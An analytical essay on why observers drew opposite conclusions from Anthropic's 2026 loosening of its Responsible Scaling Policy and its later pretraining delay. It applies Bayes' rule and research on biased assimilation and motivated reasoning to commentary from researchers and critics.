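# Why observers of AI lab safety decisions draw opposite conclusions from the same events

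## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and they revise those policies. Some revisions tighten the rules. Others are safety retreats, which are a lab's decisions to remove or loosen a stated safety commitment, whether or not they increase risk. People who follow the industry closely can see the same safety retreat as proof of bad faith or as an honest correction. They could disagree because they reason soundly from different beliefs, or because they distort the evidence to fit what they already thought.

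In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reported that their first reaction was rather negative but that they became more positive after closer reading. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gave the company credit for honesty but concluded that it had broken promises on which people relied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, said he had never given the policy any credence and asked others to notice how often his cynicism turned out right.

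### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve as of December 2025, including those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The number more than doubled in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

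These frameworks are typically built from if-then commitments. The "if" is a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's was a model able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "then" is a set of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. Many frameworks also cover cases where a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic described its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

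All twelve frameworks also allow for their own revision. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, from September 2023 to July 2026. So a revision is not in itself a breach, and much of the argument is about which revisions a reader could fairly have expected. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but developers still choose the thresholds in it.

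Outsiders have trouble seeing whether a company follows its written policy. Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic's new policy leaves the company to choose its safety goals, assess how well it is meeting them and black out parts of its risk reports. The policy requires outsiders to check those reports only in limited circumstances. The Future of Life Institute (2026) judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that company frameworks in general "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear lines of authority. Developers also often keep control of key information, according to the report summarised in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

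Better access would not remove the difficulty, because insiders are unsure too. When Anthropic (2026) announced the February change, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Readers have no agreed measure of danger for judging whether a safety retreat was justified. They have only the company's statements and actions, from which they have to infer what the people in charge want and how they would behave under pressure.

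A company's actions can be as hard to interpret as its written statements. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and its shares rose roughly 7% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Fortune). One reader can take the delay as a sign that the company will slow down without a pledge forcing it to. Another can doubt, given the share price, that the delay cost much. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay in which chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) announced the delay, adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the company's disposition, which outsiders cannot inspect.

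### Bayes' rule, and what different priors can and cannot explain

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use its odds form, which for a claim $H$ and evidence $D$ runs:

$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(\text{not }H\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

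The last fraction is the prior expressed as odds. The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, so a prior of 0.8 means odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if this ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and changes nothing if the ratio is exactly 1. Multiplying the two fractions gives the new odds.

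Suppose the claim is that a company's leaders would give up a commercial advantage to avoid a serious risk, and the evidence is a safety retreat. A supporter of the company gives the claim a probability of 0.8, and a sceptic gives it 0.2. Both agree that leaders who would give up the advantage have a 0.3 probability of making such a retreat, and that other leaders have a 0.6 probability. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.6, or 1/2, so the retreat halves each person's odds. The supporter's odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, a probability of 0.67, and the sceptic's fall from 1:4 to 1:8, a probability of 0.11.

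Both lost confidence, but the supporter still thinks the claim more likely true than false, and the sceptic still thinks the reverse. If each posted a verdict, the two might look like opposite lessons from one event, although they would reflect different levels of belief after a move in the same direction. The supporter's odds were sixteen times the sceptic's before the retreat and still are. It would take four such retreats, each independent of the others given whether the claim is true, to bring the supporter down to the 0.2 at which the sceptic began, and by then the sceptic would be below 0.02.

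Jern and colleagues point out that if two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must also agree on which hypothesis it favours, however different their priors. Different priors alone therefore cannot produce divergence, in which two people see the same evidence and the one with more confidence in a claim gains confidence while the other loses it. Nor can they produce polarization, which is divergence between people who began on opposite sides of the question. Both require the two people's likelihood ratios to fall on opposite sides of 1. This can happen when they differ in some background belief, a belief about a second matter that determines which hypothesis the evidence favours.

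Most people who react publicly to a lab's decision say how much they trust the lab, but not how much the decision changed that trust. Someone who says "I never trusted them" gives only a prior, the view they held before the decision. Priors are also hard to recover afterwards. When Yudkowsky invited others to credit his foresight, one commenter searched for a written prediction and could not find one, while another remembered him making such predictions at a 2024 gathering, in a room of more than thirty people.

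The rule also applies to one claim at a time. "The leaders act in good faith", "the company broke a promise" and "the new policy leaves the world less safe" are separate claims, and the same document can be evidence for both the first and the second. Mowshowitz came close to saying this. Some people who appear to disagree will turn out to be answering different questions.

### Six candidate explanations

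Two informed observers might reach opposite conclusions for at least six reasons. The February 2026 change provides examples of each, many of them from the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic.

1. The observers hold different priors about the lab's motives. On the question of motive itself this yields different levels, as in the worked example. On other questions it can do more. If the question is whether the new policy will make AI safer, a belief about motives becomes a background belief: extra discretion looks useful in the hands of people one trusts and alarming in the hands of people one does not.

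2. They hold different causal models of competition, that is, different beliefs about what produces what when one company slows down. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that a pause by one company, at a time when nobody can show that the risk is high, would probably look like crying wolf. A commenter replied that caution is no fixed trait of a company. A developer that races to keep up with a reckless rival has, on this view, stopped being the cautious one. Others objected to Karnofsky's treatment of weak political will as a given, since a frontier company could help to create that will by speaking up.

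3. They place different trust in their sources. Karnofsky wrote that the revision was above all a matter of learning from design flaws. An executive had told TIME, in a remark relayed in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two reasons are compatible, but a reader who discounts insiders' accounts of their own motives will lean on the second, and may suspect that the first came later.

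4. They apply different values, or different standards for what counts as a broken promise. Karnofsky had always regarded the first policy as a draft that would change, perhaps beyond recognition. One of his critics had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned and had never expected it to remove the promise to pause, and called the removal the breaking of a meaningful promise. Another held that nobody has committed to anything if they can rewrite the commitment at will.

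5. They have different information, so that the events they saw were not identical. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast. Karnofsky, in the same thread, could not recall coming across such promises first-hand. Both men read the same new policy. For one of them it contradicted a string of private conversations, and for the other it did not.

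6. At least one of them is engaged in biased assimilation or motivated reasoning, perhaps because of a stake in the outcome. A commenter was astonished that people had written walls of text about the change without mentioning that Amodei and Karnofsky stood to become billionaires when the company listed its shares. Critics can have stakes of their own. Someone who has warned for years that company pledges are worthless gains standing each time one fails.

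Disagreements over motives, competition and the reliability of sources are about facts, even if those facts are hard to establish: what the leaders would do under pressure, what rivals would have done, and how often insiders' accounts hold up. Observers who only have different information hardly disagree until they have shared what they know. The dispute about promises is partly factual. What Anthropic wrote and what its staff told people are matters of fact, but whether a company can break a promise by using a right of revision it always reserved depends on what a promise is, and more evidence about Anthropic will not settle that. Bias concerns how an observer reasons about the lab. Proving that an observer is biased proves nothing about the lab, because a person can reach a true conclusion for a bad reason.

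Several of these can hold at once, and they affect one another. The commenter with the dozen conversations had information that others lacked, and he also held a strict view of commitments. Someone in his position has reason to trust the company's staff less the next time they tell him something, and that lower trust will affect his likelihood ratio for the next revision. Anyone who attributes his anger to a single cause will probably misunderstand him.

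### Biased evaluation, biased assimilation and motivated reasoning

The last candidate on the list needs to be split, because part of what people call bias may be harmless. Biased evaluation means rating evidence as higher quality when it agrees with one's existing beliefs. This can be reasonable. An engineer who sees a demonstration of perpetual motion looks for a hidden battery, and someone with good reason to think a company is honest should scrutinize an anonymous leak that portrays it as corrupt.

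In biased assimilation, a person goes further and uses evidence already rated in that way to strengthen the belief that produced the rating. Suppose two reports on a company appear, a favourable one with a likelihood ratio of 2 and an unfavourable one with a ratio of 1/2. Taken at face value, they cancel, and the supporter and the sceptic stay at 0.8 and 0.2. But if each dismisses the unwelcome report as shoddy, giving it a ratio of 1, and counts the welcome one in full, the supporter rises to 0.89 and the sceptic falls to 0.11. The pair has then polarized even though the evidence was balanced.

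Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, named this pattern biased assimilation. They held that people with strong opinions tend to accept confirming evidence at face value, criticize disconfirming evidence, and as a result draw undue support for their opinions. The objection is that this counts the old belief twice, once as the prior and again in grading the evidence. Whether it is always an error is disputed. Fatollahi (2022), in *Conservative Treatment of Evidence*, describes biased assimilation as putting more effort into investigating evidence that disconfirms one's belief, and asks whether that has to be irrational. The practice has some justification, since time is limited and a surprising result is a sensible place to look for a mistake. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, likewise noted that the norms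 of good reasoning do not forbid every bias.

Motivated reasoning is reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, beyond what one's beliefs and the evidence support. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports experiments on affirmative action and gun control in which people rated arguments for their own side as stronger and argued against opposing arguments as they read. Taber and Lodge attributed this to motive. But a reader with a firm prior and no preference about which side is right might give similar ratings, so the ratings alone cannot show whether motive or prior belief caused them.

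People's beliefs and wishes about AI companies do not always match as closely as a partisan's do. An employee with shares may both believe and hope that the company is acting well. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster presumably hopes to be wrong, so a pessimistic reading of a company's decision fits his prior better than it fits his wishes, unless he now cares most about having been right.

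## What observers said about actual lab decisions

Public reactions to a lab's decisions can show that observers reason in a particular way, but not how often they do. Anthropic made two such decisions in 2026, loosening its safety framework in February and slowing its own work in November. Some commenters explained their reasoning fully enough to show which premises their conclusions depended on.

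### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions called the set of safeguards for each capability threshold an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, which the company activated in May 2025, deals mainly with people of modest means and expertise who want help with chemical or biological weapons. ASL-4 and above were for later models, and Anthropic left them largely undefined. Williams and Freund compared the old text with the new, and these are the main differences they found:

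| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic commits to pause if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place | No such commitment |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic starts from a high level and may lower it if rivals do less | Anthropic starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | A commitment for a later safety level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
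| AI that does AI research | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risk acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level remote researcher | The threshold is a model that packs two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and the written argument is a recommendation to the industry |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | A Risk Report on overall danger every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
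| Plans | Broad standards for later levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |

Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, so the safety retreat concerned its future conduct. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival with more effective safeguards, if it could do so at comparable cost. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the company has heavily redacted the report and the model is highly capable, a threshold Williams and Freund call a very high bar. Anthropic said that its models at the time did not require such a review but that it was already running pilots.

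The old pledge always included an exception. In the first version it applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover a rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and if it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz replies that the exception was for a case where somebody else got there first, whereas the company is now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds ahead of everyone. Both descriptions fit the text. Given the exception's exact terms, the February change took away less assurance than it would seem to a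 reader who had missed the exception, but more than Williams and Freund allow.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. For the third, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had considered defining the later safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would violate the spirit of the policy.

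Karnofsky's own post also cites incentives. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next major thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the matching security ready by then without a pause, possibly of years, or something close to one. Everyone involved therefore had a motive to find that the models were still below the thresholds. He wanted no drastic consequence to depend on the risk assessments, so that staff could write them honestly.

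Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote in its changelog that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Someone who trusts the company would see this as evidence that the thresholds had stopped working, just as Karnofsky described, while someone who doesn't would see it as evidence that the company dropped a set of rules when they were close to applying.

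Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified what counts as doubling the rate of AI progress and stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of the three restored the commitment to pause. The statement about remaining free to pause probably changed few minds, because people who trusted the company already assumed it was, and critics objected that pausing had become optional.

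### The company's defence and what it assumes

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the simplest version of the defence. He said the company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if it stopped training models, and he denied that it was making a U-turn. If others went ahead, Anthropic would probably lose its relevance as an innovator that understands the technology. The argument holds only if rivals would carry on when one company stops, and if the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. It also depends on the people at Anthropic using their new discretion well, which no fact about competition can establish.

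People outside the company can accept all this too. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, wrote that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024, when they might have been first steps towards an international agreement. He thought that hope was gone, and that racing was now the right move for most people alive today as well as for profit. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with the first part of this and added that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by now.

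Karnofsky's defence also assumes that each modest safety improvement lowers the risk a little. He wants the most risk reduction for a given burden on the business, and he does not think the world must choose between dramatically better safety measures and near-certain disaster. His best example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He believes the old policy drove many teams at Anthropic to make models more robust on a few dangerous topics than they otherwise would have. In his view, the target worked because it was both ambitious and achievable, and he modelled the Roadmap on it. He admits that he is unsure whether the robustness was worth the effort, and that nobody yet knows whether goals will push the company as hard as the threat of a pause did.

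Someone who thinks only drastic measures will help can accept every fact in this account and still consider the trade a bad one, because they believe the achievable goals are too small.

Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning about collective action, but argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should be pushing harder for it. They also think Anthropic could have kept more firm commitments without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

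### The charge of a broken promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, is the commenter who said staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. He had sought out those conversations because he thought Anthropic had already gone back on an earlier understanding that it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Many employees denied that any such promise existed, but by his account they told him in almost every conversation that the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. People at Anthropic also gave Ruben Bloom reasons to worry less, citing the frontier promise in 2022 and later the RSP instead. Both men therefore judged the February change as the second disappointment of the same kind.

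Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy. In remarks that *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces, he calls it "obviously unworkable" for a company with Anthropic's aims. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks that stopping because of the RSP would only look like self-sabotage. He complains instead that the company gained from an impression it should never have given. He argues that its employees won social licence to work there and that critics left them alone.

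Habryka and Karnofsky agree that the old commitments were a mistake and that Anthropic was right to drop them, but they disagree about what it owes to people who believed in them. An observer who posts as 1a3orn noticed at the time that critics of the change tended to talk about promises and duties, while its defenders talked about consequences. Habryka answered that both were right. Mowshowitz went further and wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to honour the old policy merely because it had said it would.

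The written evidence for the promise includes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the bolded passage in which Anthropic committed to pause, and called such criticism exceedingly lazy. After February, he explained that he had claimed only that the text set clear conditions, not that they would stay the same. Habryka thinks this misses the point, because a company that can change the conditions whenever it wants has not told anyone when it will pause. Mowshowitz sided with Habryka on a plain reading. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context, although he expected that the general pattern they described was real.

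Four well-informed people read the same few sentences and disagreed about what they meant. They differed in how much they had heard staff talk about the policy, and each seems to have interpreted the exchange in light of that experience. Secret information cannot explain the disagreement, since all four had the text.

Thomas considered version 3.0 an improvement, but said that while reading drafts he had felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, asked him when the commitments had stopped being firm, and charged that Anthropic and its staff had used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to impose hard rules. Thomas conceded that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a far more ironclad commitment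 than the company now recognised, and wrote that this showed poor judgment, including his own. He rejected the charge about regulation because he thought voluntary commitments were meant to make it easier to write them into law.

Thomas said there had never been a single moment of decision, but that staff had had access to early discussion of something like the new regime since January 2025. The company published version 2.2 that May and still called it a public commitment. A critic can infer that Anthropic kept advertising a promise while its staff were discussing how to replace it. A defender can answer that an early discussion is not a decision, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the changes only very recently. Neither inference is unreasonable. Which one a reader finds natural probably depends on how much they already trusted the company, and the dates alone are too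 little evidence to change that.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic no longer had commitments, only statements of intent, and he objected when employees started using the word "committed" again about the new policy. He also disagreed with Karnofsky about the public anger. Karnofsky saw people treating a first draft as a set of hard promises, and took this as one more reason to avoid hard promises. Mowshowitz saw the anger as the enforcement mechanism, since no court enforces a voluntary promise and it can bind a company only if breaking it is embarrassing. They differ on whether the expectation of public anger makes companies safer or only makes them more reluctant to promise anything.

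He also said what would prove him wrong, which few commentators do. If Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly", he would say publicly that he had been mistaken, and he asked his readers to remind him.

### Observers who expected little

Williams and Freund were less worried than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. On that assumption, they compared three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, which it believed would make it lose its influence on safety. It could keep the commitment and use the exit, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures. They preferred the last option, but they thought its success depended on how Anthropic carried it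 out and on whether other companies used it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering any transparency in return.

Yudkowsky began from much the same forecast. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to later do something safe and expensive had reneged when the time came. The one exception he named was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who turned down higher offers for his company to sell to Google with an ethics board as part of the deal. Google then let him down over the board. The journalist Garrison Lovely likewise called the change inevitable. He argued that a company can never decide not to race once it has decided that the race is better with it taking part.

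These observers shared a low expectation but reached very different verdicts. Williams and Freund asked which policy was best for a company that was not going to pause anyway, while Yudkowsky and Lovely asked whether anyone should rely on companies' promises at all. Someone could consistently believe both that Anthropic chose the best policy open to it and that self-regulation is a farce.

None of them had much to learn from the event itself. Someone who had given the pledge a 5% chance of holding could lower that estimate by at most five percentage points when it failed. The strength of a reaction is a poor guide to how much someone's beliefs changed. A LessWrong commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, wrote one of the fiercest comments in the discussion, although he said the weakening of the policy was already "priced in" and had hardly changed what he believed about it. He was angry that the company's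 leaders had publicly disparaged the idea of a pause for years.

Others said they had changed their views. One reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote that they had failed at judging trustworthiness and no longer took anything Anthropic publishes at face value. Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's, was slowly coming to think that he would have predicted the labs better if he had assumed that many of their idealists were like Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX, in their readiness to rationalise broken promises. Chris Painter of METR thought the news revealed more about society than about Anthropic. He took it as further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI, since the methods for assessing danger are falling behind the models. He liked the new emphasis on public risk reports, but feared that without a fixed threshold the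 danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

Some of the people quoted here approved of the policy, and some gave Anthropic credit for candour, but none wrote that the February change had made them trust the company's motives more. Those who reported a change in trust all said it had fallen. Observers split between "bad faith" and "honest correction" here mostly because they started with different levels of trust and were answering different questions. It is hard to find divergence in the strict sense, where the same event raises some observers' trust and lowers others'.

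### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced a decision that went the other way. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage of his essay that StanislavKrym (2026) copied out for LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The model will presumably come out later as a result, but Anthropic did not hold back a finished product or stop its other research. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, both called the decision a training delay. The headline of Nolan's article instead described a pause in the release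 of the next model, although the text below it described a delay in training.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He described six weeks as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. In the same essay, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

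The delay was also part of a package. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than a hundred others, including some senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It would also try a 14-day wait before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days.

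Earlier events offer some support to each side. The company had gone public eleven days before in the largest share offering on record, which Ortutay puts at $81 billion. More than a hundred protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a few days before that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. So the company had a reputation to repair. But in September, before the listing and those protests, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, so the delay did at least match a position he had already taken in public.

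The 7% rise in the share price is weaker evidence of what investors thought of the delay than it looks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, which implies a previous close of about $91.50. The shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 only the week before, so they had already climbed by about a tenth from that low before Amodei published anything. Over the same weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption, which the company has not confirmed. Investors therefore had several things to react to that Monday, and their response to the delay cannot be separated from the rest using the price alone.

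The first commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about motive within hours. Roger Dearnaley pointed to the staff transfers and the work on security as costly actions and argued that Anthropic's refusal to stop on its own was rational. In his example, the probability that things go well is about 80% if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and about 60% if a rival does, so stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by about 20 percentage points. His conclusion follows from these numbers, but a critic of Anthropic would not grant that the first is so much higher than the second.

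A commenter called Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell if the six-week pause was "safety-washing", since the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young thought somebody inside would blow the whistle if so. Afterimage thought a fake pause would lose the company its remaining trust for very little gain, at least until the final months before superintelligence. Heather Cam became slightly more afraid that the pause was a feint after noticing that it would end at about the time the new US Congress took its seats.

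Archimedes had found the gap in the evidence, which is that outsiders do not know Anthropic's original schedule. A delay is a sacrifice only if the company would otherwise have started sooner. Young and Afterimage filled the gap with assumptions about employees and incentives, and Cam with one about political timing. Unlike the February readings, these point in opposite directions. Dearnaley treats the announcement as support for the claim that the company cares about safety, while Cam treats it as slight evidence against that claim. But the commenters gave no figures for their trust in Anthropic before and after the announcement, so their comments suggest divergence without establishing it.

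In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated how much time the delay would gain, without addressing motive. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the pretraining delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. The 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic maintained it throughout the rapid AI progress the group expects. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

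Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" and Lifland's estimate of two to three days can both be right. Amodei was comparing six weeks with the distance between competitors, which is roughly what the company stands to lose. Lifland was estimating what the world gains when one stage of training starts late and the rest of the research continues. Amodei's comparison is relevant to whether Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but a real sacrifice could still achieve very little, so Lifland's estimate is more relevant to whether the world is safer.

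Lifland thought the essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an agreement with China. Given that belief, almost nothing a single company could do in November would have satisfied him, so we can learn little about Anthropic from his disappointment.

Mowshowitz (2026), one of the critics of the February change quoted above, also wrote about Amodei's November essay, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He strongly agreed with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to regulate the most advanced AI more strictly and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. He did not accept Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it and sometimes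 does not. He also considers even the best current safety standard, which Anthropic wants others to copy, woefully inadequate.

This is close to his position in April, when he expected Anthropic to behave better than the minimum it had promised but refused to call that a commitment. The delay is also relevant to the test he set himself then. It is unclear whether six weeks is an "extended" period, and whether the delay was importantly costly depends on a schedule that outsiders have not seen. He defined neither term, so an admirer of the company could now claim that it has begun to meet the test, and he could reasonably answer that it has not. His test is still worth more than most of the commentary, because he wrote it eight months before there was anything to apply it to.

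Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, commented on Amodei's September essay, not on the delay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and noted that Anthropic was winning that competition as it prepared to list its shares. But he did not want Amodei or the industry to set the pace. A sincere delay would not answer this objection and might even strengthen it, since a chief executive would again be deciding by himself how fast to go.

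### OpenAI as a comparison

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The second version of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. For most of a year, both companies' policies let them relax their safeguards because of what a competitor did.

Observers may still have good reason to judge the two companies differently. One reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was distressed that people who worry about AI were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in this reader's view laughs at the idea of safety. This could be a double standard, or it could follow from Mowshowitz's argument that a broken promise does more damage when more people relied on it. By that measure, a company that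 had promised less, or that fewer people had believed, would do less damage by going back on its promises. But the measure also rewards companies for never promising anything, and people who use it should acknowledge this.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed a way to slow down AI development. Developers would agree on common limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The proposal does not commit OpenAI to pausing alone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged a simple version of it good but worse than other ways of slowing progress, partly because developers could game the measure.

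Lifland had published his reaction to Anthropic's delay one day earlier. He judged both companies' steps by how much they would slow dangerous capabilities, and found both welcome but too small. Two verdicts are a small sample, but they are consistent with someone applying a fixed standard.

### What the reactions leave out

All these people chose to speak. Their reactions leave out readers who were indifferent to the new policy in February, and employees who were dismayed but stayed quiet because they owned shares. Many of the February reactions also come from a single post by Mowshowitz, who picked the remarks he found worth answering. He quoted people on both sides, including several Anthropic employees, but a critic's selection can show the range of opinion better than it shows how common each view was.

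Nobody measured what the commentators believed beforehand, and those who later said they had expected little were relying on memory. The closest thing to a dated record concerns Hubinger, who once predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April it stood at about 0%. But the price reflects what traders thought, so it doesn't show what any of the commentators believed the day before the announcement.

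Observers were often describing different events. In February, some were reacting to the loss of the pause commitment and others to the arrival of Risk Reports. Thomas predicted very little discussion of whether the new policy was any good, and listed the criticisms he would have liked to see, such as complaints about vague goals in the Roadmap. In November, a reader who saw only Nolan's headline learned that Anthropic was holding back a model, while a reader of the essay learned that Anthropic would start training one later. Dearnaley was also judging the staff transfers. If two of these readers reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic, one would first have to check whether they had been told the same thing.

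## When one piece of evidence should move two careful reasoners apart

When Anthropic announced its delay in November, Dearnaley counted the news in the company's favour and Cam counted it slightly against. Both could be reasoning well. Jern and colleagues illustrate why with an unfinished chess game that Smith and Jones have left in a faculty lounge. Two spectators, Alice and Bob, agree that white has the stronger position. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob believes Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is. They agree about the board and about what good play looks like, but for the claim that Smith is better, the position has a likelihood ratio above 1 for Alice and below 1 for Bob.

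One of them has the colours wrong and could find out by asking Smith. In November the missing fact was Anthropic's original schedule. Outsiders have to guess it, and their guess determines which conclusion they draw from the announcement.

### Two families of networks

Jern and colleagues asked which situations allow this. They draw each situation as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every uncertain matter is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects how probable the second is. The two people must agree on the arrows and the conditional probabilities that go with them, and may differ only in their priors for the root nodes, those that no arrow enters. Without some such condition the exercise would be pointless, because people who disagree about how everything is connected can draw any conclusion from any evidence.

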